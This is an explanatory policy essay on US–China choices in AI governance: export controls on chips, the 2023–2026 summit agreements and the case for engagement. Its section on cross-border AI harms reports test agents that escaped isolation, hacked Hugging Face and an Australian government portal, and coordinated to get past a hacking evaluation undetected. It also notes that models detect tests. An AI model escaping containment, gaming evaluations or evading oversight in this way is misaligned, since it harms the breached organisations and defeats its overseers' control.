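# Engaging or containing China in AI governance, and the evidence for selective cooperation

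## What engagement, containment and selective cooperation mean

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a reason to work with China or to hold it back. In one week of November 2026 the United States did some of both. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to rent advanced American chips that they may not freely buy. Three days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep the technology under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The chip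 rule took effect the same day, according to a law firm's note to clients, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The two governments act as though this apparent contradiction did not exist. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. Xi asked for AI coordination anyway, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Some analysts do expect the contradiction to cause trouble. CNA's *Warm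 embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs among the things that could test the thaw.

### Three positions on a range

Engagement means seeking talks, shared rules or joint work with China on AI. Its supporters argue that some of the risks are ones no country can handle alone. Containment means limiting China's access to advanced AI and its influence over AI rules, mainly by denying it chips, chipmaking tools, models and know-how. Selective cooperation means making agreements on single issues while the wider rivalry and its restrictions continue.

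Engagement, containment and selective cooperation are points on a range. Someone at the far engagement end would be willing to relax chip restrictions in return for a broad AI treaty. The strictest advocate of containment would refuse even to meet, believing that a meeting lends Beijing standing. Most proposals fall between these extremes and are harder to label.

An advocate of engagement and an advocate of selective cooperation might sign the same agreement and differ only in what they expect to follow from it. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, applied the engagement reasoning to farm trade, saying the two governments may want to start with something relatively easy because early results build mutual trust. He counted AI and chip controls among the hard subjects. Advocates of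 selective cooperation do not rely on that trust. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a case where reducing a risk required collective action. The agreement did not affect American controls on AI chips, which were two years old by then.

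A supporter of containment can also accept an agreement like that, as long as it doesn't require giving China chips or know-how, which is roughly Bessent's position.

### Talks, rules, research and chips

A single range only goes so far, because "cooperating with China on AI" covers at least four activities, and they carry quite different costs.

Talking commits the participants to little beyond attending. This category includes the incident channel, a direct line that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up so that each government can warn the other of serious AI incidents. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure, meaning that it lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may possess.

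Agreeing to rules means accepting a limit on one's own conduct, and a person can want talks without wanting rules. Trump is an example. In Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, he said that AI was almost entirely a good thing but needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Both Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrast this with Xi's appeal for cooperation. Yet if Bessent's account is right, Trump did not object to a rule about military AI with one other country. He seems to object more to global regulation, or to rules that would bind American companies, than to rules as such.

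Bucknall and colleagues distinguish *coordination*, in which parties state a common aim and pursue it in parallel, from *collaboration*, in which they do the work together. The statement that ministers from 27 nations and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024 is an example of coordination, while the joint exercise run by the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, is an example of collaboration. Most of the collaboration between the United States and China happens without the governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries work together more than those of any other pair, including on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

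The usual objection to joint research is technology transfer, the passing of useful knowledge, goods or skills to another country, whether by agreement, leakage or theft. But countries sometimes transfer technology on purpose. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American weapons. It is harder to say whether sharing AI safety techniques would be as beneficial and as safe.

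Finally, trading in chips is commerce, which two countries can allow or refuse without discussing safety. They can also allow only some sales. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few.

Describing a person or government as "for" or "against" cooperation tells a reader very little, because it is ordinary to support some of these activities and oppose others. The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that export controls are a critical tool of national security. In the same testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), he urged both countries to consider common safety protocols and suggested channels for sharing information about suspicious uses of AI. Beijing wants the safety talks but objects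 to the controls. Bessent wants a rule on military AI, tighter chip limits and a lasting American lead.

### The technical terms

Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A company can own the chips or rent time on somebody else's, which lawyers call remote access. Chan put Microsoft's capital spending on AI at about $80 billion in 2025, and the planned investment of Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, at about $53 billion over three years.

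Export controls are laws that require a licence to sell listed goods, software or services to a foreign country or buyer. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant departure from that advice. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop buyers from getting round the existing limits through data centres in third countries. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese company.

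A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. There is no agreed way to decide which models qualify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Governments that want something countable have used training compute. This is one of several definitions collected in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which also lists the view that the term is hype. The choice is difficult for anyone drafting an agreement, because compute is easier to count than capability, but developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. In April 2026, Chan estimated that the capability gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, was "several months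 or more".

One way to narrow that gap is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of its abilities. Anthropic, an American developer, has attributed large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but does not think they fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

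The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or change it. Many top Chinese models are open-weight, while most top American ones are available only to paying customers through the developer's own service. No government can recall the copies once the parameters are published, so an agreement about the dangers of open-weight models would have to take effect before release.

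Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, member states flew unarmed aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first. With AI, it is often unclear what an inspector would look at. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability even if a rival lets them in. The Shenzhen pledge on military AI has the more basic problem that neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Within one sentence, Bessent went from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", which is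 a very different promise. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general call for human control but no military pledge.

### Four kinds of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. That sorting works well for scientists, but the argument about China needs a slightly different one, because it depends on whether two rival states fear the same thing or fear each other.

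Misuse by non-state groups is the clearest shared fear. Criminals or terrorists might use AI to attack computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such a weapon. Borders offer little protection against misuse, since, as Chan describes, a sophisticated attacker could split requests between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious. States carry out cyberattacks too, however, and Bessent cites "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks as a reason to stay ahead of China.

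In accidents and loss of control, an AI system does something its developer did not intend. In the extreme case, people can no longer correct or stop it. These failures also cross borders. Veja mentions that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages. A Chinese company's agents could presumably break into foreign government sites too, without anyone in Beijing wanting it.

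Military escalation belongs partly to the shared fears and partly to the rivalry. The danger is that AI speeds up or misreads a crisis, or acts before a person has decided anything. This danger exists because two armed states distrust each other, but neither gains from a war that starts by mistake, which is why they could reach the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. The general literature gives military escalation less attention than one might expect. For instance, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* acknowledges the importance of military AI but leaves it out of scope.

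The remaining risk is that one state will dominate another, and this risk comes entirely from the rivalry. Bessent considers a lasting American lead in AI the best defence, while Beijing sees that lead as the threat. The two governments might agree on some mutual restraint, but they cannot both get what they want.

Much of the disagreement arises because a measure against one of these risks can make another worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, improves both safety and performance. Bucknall and colleagues call such performance gains from safety methods "capability externalities". If American researchers shared the next such method with Chinese colleagues, they might reduce the risk of accidents but also shrink the American lead. Someone who worries mostly about loss of control would accept that, while someone who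 worries mostly about dominance would not. An advocate of selective cooperation would look for a method that improves safety without improving performance.

### What divides the positions

How much weight to give each risk is partly a matter of values, and evidence won't settle it. But the positions also rest on claims about the world that evidence can support or weaken:

- What does Beijing want from AI diplomacy, and does it take the risks seriously enough to keep an agreement that costs it something?
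- Do export controls keep China behind, and would a wider American lead make anyone safer?
- How much useful technology does cooperation on safety give away?
- What have rivals managed to agree and verify in arms control, and how well has climate cooperation with China survived bad relations?
- Which narrow AI agreements could each side check, and would they outlast the next quarrel over chips or Taiwan?

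## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023

The American and Chinese governments have promised each other less about AI than the 2026 headlines might suggest, and they have put even less in writing. Most of their written commitments are about communication: a dialogue, an emergency line, and a date for the next exchange. The main exception is a 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. The other promises that would limit what either side does with AI come from remarks Trump and Bessent made around the Shenzhen summit, and none appear in Beijing's published account.

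### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met in November 2023 in Woodside, California, where the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting a hotline between the capitals for AI emergencies, according to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times account. Officials got permission to start talks in 2024, but they did not set up the hotline, and the two governments took almost three more years to agree to create one.

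The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Washington's large delegation, which included technical experts, arrived with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

The newspaper did not name those four people, and the former officials it quotes by name, including Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, are American. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. A Chinese delegate might reply that the Americans came to discuss a danger that did not exist yet but would not discuss the existing chip restrictions. On either account, the two delegations came to discuss different things.

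Biden and Xi got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting include this. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much bigger promise because command and control also covers the sensors that warn of an attack and the systems that carry orders. The Lima statement rules out rather little, since a military could use AI in all of those and still leave the decision to a person.

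Sullivan nevertheless called it "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

The governments did not hold another dialogue on AI until September 2026, more than two years after Geneva. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the idea was revived by alarm in both capitals over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had developed but held back from general release. People across the industry and the US government considered it an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into banks, hospitals and government databases. In the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly considered reviving the emergency line.

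This model had an effect that the warnings in Geneva did not, probably because China could treat loss of control as a theory, while an American tool for breaking into computer networks was a practical problem. Washington also had to expect that Chinese developers would eventually build something similar.

This explanation comes from the American side, however, and the Chinese foreign ministry gave a more general one. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to work together on developing and governing the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described a worry in both capitals about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, which is consistent with the Mythos explanation but doesn't prove it. Trump and Xi's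 plans to meet several times in 2026 probably also helped, because each meeting gave officials a deadline.

Even then, formal talks with China on AI governance had "almost no support from U.S. policymakers," Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times. A senior official said just before the Beijing trip that the administration wanted a channel but had not decided what it would look like or how formal it would be.

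### Beijing in May, and the first exchange in September

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. They agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but the subject was easy to miss in the summit documents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and is largely about deals. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* pointed out that neither government's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology.

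Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two governments' readouts and found that they meant different things by "strategic stability". The White House meant a relationship calm enough to produce aircraft orders and farm sales. Beijing meant that the United States should keep competition within "proper limits" and respect China's core interests. The White House called two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the cornerstone of the agreement. The Board of Trade is for "non-sensitive goods", and Liu infers that the governments were leaving out AI and advanced chips.

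On 19 May, after the summit, Guo confirmed the agreement to hold an AI dialogue in answer to a question at a daily briefing. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first session would probably take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

The two sides held their first AI dialogue in an odd setting, the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, in the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, listed the trade subjects, including tariff cuts and the new trade and investment bodies, but said only that the AI dialogue had taken place.

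Treasury Secretary Bessent focused on the emergency line in his meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At least some of the officials in charge of the AI talks were therefore also in charge of tariffs. Two years earlier in Geneva, the Americans had been dismayed when the Chinese brought up export controls at a meeting about safety, but now both governments had made their safety talks part of a trade negotiation.

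This arrangement helps in some ways, because trade officials meet often and have the leaders' attention, but it also makes it easier for one side to hold up the AI talks over a trade dispute. The Americans tried to keep chips separate. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said the September negotiations had not covered selling them, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

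### The September summit in Washington

Late on 25 September, the day Xi's visit ended, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. According to the passage, the two countries had established a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

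China's foreign ministry issued its own account the next day. The ministry's eight-point consensus included the dialogue, another round in November and the incident channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. These are the two countries' best-documented AI commitments of 2026, because each government published them and the two versions match.

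They do differ on the name. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese ministry said that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". This politely acknowledges the American term without adopting it, and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI". The name itself hardly matters, but the White House reported a joint agreement where Beijing described an American preference. That is a reason for caution about later American accounts of what Xi accepted.

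The leaders also described their aims differently. Trump said before the summit that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasts a US government focused on its lead with a Chinese government that publicly emphasises oversight. The difference was smaller in practice, since neither leader offered to slow AI development. Both had resisted calls to do so from parts of the American technology industry, according to ABP Live.

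The governments also did not explain what the channel was for. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Greer noted that most governments have no department for AI, so it isn't obvious whom to call.

### What each side says about Shenzhen

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that Trump and Xi would "advance" the dialogue at their next summit, in Shenzhen, and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The exchange on testing would be the most technical thing the two governments had done together on AI, but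 Bessent described it as an expectation, and the Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention it.

The presidents met on 19 November. The American account of what they agreed on AI came only in spoken remarks over two days. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters at the White House that they were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

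Also on 20 November, Bessent announced the pledge on humans in military decisions in an interview with CNBC. This might be one of the guardrails Trump had in mind, but neither man is reported to have connected the two. It may be safest to read "minimum guardrails" as an intention to agree on something later. Even that is a change for Trump, who in September was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. By November he was under pressure at home over a series of technology outages and had just replaced the White House's cyber director.

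Beijing's written account is much more general. On AI, the Xinhua version that Global Times (2026) printed contains only Xi's call for coordination on safety risks and for human control. It does not mention guardrails, military decisions or model testing. Chinese state media's report on Trump's press conference, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), includes his remark that the two countries *could* work together on safeguards, but does not say that Xi had agreed to any.

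### How much weight the military pledge can bear

The pledge on military decisions would be the most important of these promises if both governments meant it, but so far the only evidence for it is Bessent's word. The White House published a text about the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on the morning of 20 November. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that the pledge was not in any written statement released after the talks.

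Beijing's silence on AI does not show that nobody raised it. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that the Chinese readout also left out the trade truce, farm purchases, rare earths, chip controls and the two detained Americans whose release Washington wants. Trump says that he and Xi did discuss trade. The White House also left Taiwan out of its May fact sheet, although Beijing called it the most important issue between the two countries.

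The substance of the pledge is also plausible, because Beijing had already accepted in Lima that humans should control nuclear use, and Xi called for human control of AI in general at both autumn summits. But the Chinese readout has a sentence about AI where a military pledge would have fitted easily, and it doesn't mention one. Bessent may have reported Xi's usual line about human control as a specific promise, much as the White House did with the term "super intelligence". Xi may instead have agreed in private to something he did not want to publish, and the public record doesn't show which happened.

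Even a confirmed pledge would need to define human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is involved in the decision, but that involvement may not make anyone safer.

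The leaders did endorse one security text in Shenzhen, a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Global Times's summary of the declaration does not mention AI.

### The November round, the incident channel and Miami

It isn't clear that the November round of the Super Intelligence Dialogue was a separate meeting. The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the Trump–Xi meeting itself, and Bessent's remark that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue fits that reading. But in September Greer spoke of another meeting between American and Chinese representatives within a month, which sounds like a session for officials. VOA, KJZZ and Global Times do not mention one in their accounts of the trip. If the presidents' conversation was the November round, the dialogue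 has had one working session so far, inside the trade talks. Neither government has published what the officials said there.

The incident channel seems to be unfinished. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were setting it up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The accounts of Shenzhen do not mention its opening. Neither government has publicly named the offices at each end or said which incidents it would cover.

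Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December (NCUSCR, *Summarizing Shenzhen*, 2026), which would be their fourth meeting this year. The reports of Shenzhen do not mention any AI decision planned for Miami. China's foreign ministry said that the two sides would draw up an "action plan" for their relationship, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* notes that the ministry gave no details or timeline. Trade may take up most of the Miami meeting because the trade truce runs out in January.

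Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute of China studies at a Taiwanese university, told the same outlet that the summits had served Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The record on AI so far is consistent with that view, but equally consistent with two governments starting with the easy parts after barely discussing the subject for two years. An open channel or a written definition of the guardrails would be evidence against Kuo's view, and another summit that produced neither would be evidence for it.

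| Commitment | Date | Form | Who has confirmed it | Could the other side observe compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI risk | November 2023, Woodside | Leaders' agreement | Both; officials met in Geneva in May 2024 | Yes, the meeting took place |
| Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024, Lima | A line in each government's written account | Both | No; it would need access to secret command systems |
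| Hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | May 2026, Beijing; set up formally in September | Chinese briefing in May, written by both in September | Both | Yes; a first session took place in September |
| Hold the next exchange by November | September 2026, Washington | Written by both | Both | Yes, but whether the Shenzhen meeting counted is unclear |
| Establish an incident channel | September 2026, Washington | Written by both | Both | Partly; each side can see that the line works, but may never learn of an incident the other conceals |
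| Speed up work on military crisis communications | September 2026, Washington | Public statements by both | Both | Partly; each side can see new arrangements, but the two set no public target |
| Exchange best practices for testing models before release | 10 November 2026, New York | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | United States only | Yes for the exchange itself; no for whether a developer uses the practices |
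| Set "minimum" or "joint" guardrails | 19–20 November 2026, Shenzhen and Washington | Trump's spoken remarks | United States only | No; nobody has defined them |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | 19 November 2026, Shenzhen; announced the next day | Bessent's spoken remarks | United States only | No; it has no published text and concerns secret military procedures |

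## The case for engagement

People who favour engagement think the promises Washington and Beijing have made so far are much too small for the danger. They argue that some AI harms cross borders, so a country that regulates its own developers well can still suffer from a model built elsewhere. They also argue that developers and governments take more risks when they expect a rival to do the same. If both claims are right, each country is safer when the other's developers are careful, and each government should be willing to make concessions in return for the other's caution.

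Just before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, wrote *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank bases its case for engagement on self-interest and says the talks don't need mutual trust.

### AI agents in other people's systems

Until 2026, an AI accident that could spread across borders was mostly a prediction. Then in July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research prototype called IM1 drove most of the activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The agents used software flaws and exposed passwords to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and took full control of one. Some copied private evaluation data into a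 public dataset.

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. People had first thought that one or two were responsible. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a hacking evaluation. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) adds that the agents also gained control over sensitive systems at OpenAI, and that two later generations of agents continued the work undetected for weeks.

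Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*), and Meta made a similar disclosure a week later (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that some models broke out of isolation, while others, which testers had told were in a simulation, found an internet connection that a configuration error had left open.

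The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for engagement than its size suggests, because one American company's agents broke into another American company. The OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal did cross a border. The portal held health data, as VOA reported, and Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. The methods used at Hugging Face, stolen passwords and software flaws, would also work against servers in Shanghai.

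The known damage has been modest. OpenAI said the July attack did not affect customer data or the availability of services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar behaviour could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No accident so far has caused damage close to that scale. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American aviation in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that AI was the cause, but IBTimes UK reports that investigators attributed them to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem.

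The timing of the July disclosures may matter more to the two governments than the damage. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack and admitted its part on 21 July. So for three days after the announcement, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were behind the attack. If the target had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have seen a large attack coming from American systems, and Washington could not have explained it. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this could destabilise a crisis.

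This is a good argument for the incident channel, but it also shows that the channel could do little alone. On 17 July an American official would have had nothing to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

### Why safeguards at home are not enough

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that people can misuse an AI model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. How much one country's safeguards help depends a good deal on whether the model is open-weight.

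Sebastian Mallaby writes on finance and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank. In a podcast debate, CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), he described a large cyberattack in which hackers in Mexico used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Both companies cut off the hackers' access. American precautions therefore helped people in another country. Nobody could have cut the hackers off from an open-weight model running on their own computers. Mallaby concludes that an American ban on powerful open-weight models would achieve little while Chinese laboratories kept publishing theirs, and that the two countries therefore have to agree on one.

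His opponent in the debate was Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House. McGuire agreed that powerful open-weight models are dangerous, but said the best of them come from China, so anyone who worries about them should want to constrain China's AI. An advocate of engagement therefore has to show both that foreign models can hurt Americans and that persuading Chinese developers to be careful would work better than slowing them down.

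### Why each side might cut corners

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Chinese state television had recently asked whether the United States should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. Both statements, quoted by the Center for American Progress, give the other country's conduct as a reason not to act first.

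In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, and Grace Werner argue that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, they might respond with anything from weaker safety precautions to war. Brundage and Werner therefore think American leaders should make clear that they do not intend to use AI to undermine the party's rule.

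Talk of a race with China can also weaken domestic safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen opposed AI safety regulation and called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. An agreement with China would make that argument harder to use.

But China is only one reason American developers hurry. They also compete with one another for customers and investors, and an agreement with Beijing would leave that competition in place. They can also slow down without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after the July incidents, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Formal models of racing, covered in the discussion of export controls, describe more exactly when a rival's progress makes a developer less careful.

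### What each side would gain

The United States has helped a rival out of self-interest before, when it shared the basic designs of permissive action links with Moscow. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer for the same reason, as long as the help does not also advance Chinese AI. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might benefit from publishing research on how to control AI models even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the findings into models that people download worldwide.

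Engagement could help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power. The Center for American Progress argues that an uncontrolled AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the party's rule, and that Chinese leaders probably fear an American company's model more than one from their own laboratories. This is a guess about what they think, but a reasonable one, because the companies that disclosed the 2026 incidents were American.

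### What the advocates propose

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to begin with an American technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. The American delegation would then ask whether China was open to "pacing", or deliberately moderating the speed of AI development. The idea came from an open letter that more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed, although the letter did not specify how pacing would work.

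The paper listed five things the governments could agree on:

- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase taken from Chinese state television, that would justify slowing down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on controlling models;
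- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control.

The governments agreed to the line and set a date for further talks, the items that required the least of them. They have published no definition of a threat, no commitment to share research and no joint statement on loss of control, and neither has publicly accepted pacing.

Brundage and Werner proposed an "AI deal" in April 2025, well before the incidents. They argued that China will eventually have very powerful AI whatever the United States does, because it has the engineers and Washington cannot keep it short of computing power forever. Under the deal, each country would develop guardrails against catastrophic harm while both kept competing. Each would check on the other, probably by tracking computing power use. They thought Trump's taste for deals based on interests could make this easier for him than for a president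 who wanted to defend a liberal world order. They also wanted talks to start before Beijing fully mobilised its industry behind AI.

Mallaby models his proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He separates the danger from China, which deterrence might handle, from the danger that criminals and terrorists will get hold of powerful AI. To reduce the second danger, he told The Wire China, both governments would review models before release, much as the FDA reviews medicines, and would forbid open weights for dangerous ones. Other countries would get access to AI if they accepted the same rules. He expects them to accept because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

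Mallaby would consider loosening the chip controls in return for such a treaty, partly because he thinks the controls have failed, but he would not give them up unilaterally. His proposal goes well beyond an exchange of safety information, and he is "not at all certain" that China would agree.

Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, and Triolo argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that an AI arms race between the United States and China could have no winners. Triolo developed the case that year in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build AI that matches humans at most tasks will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. If Beijing believed this too, and thought an American company was close, it might attack data centres or move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. It could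 do so even if it had misjudged the company's progress. The essay calls for creating a standing bilateral forum, admitting Chinese companies to industry safety bodies, and loosening controls on some hardware for running models.

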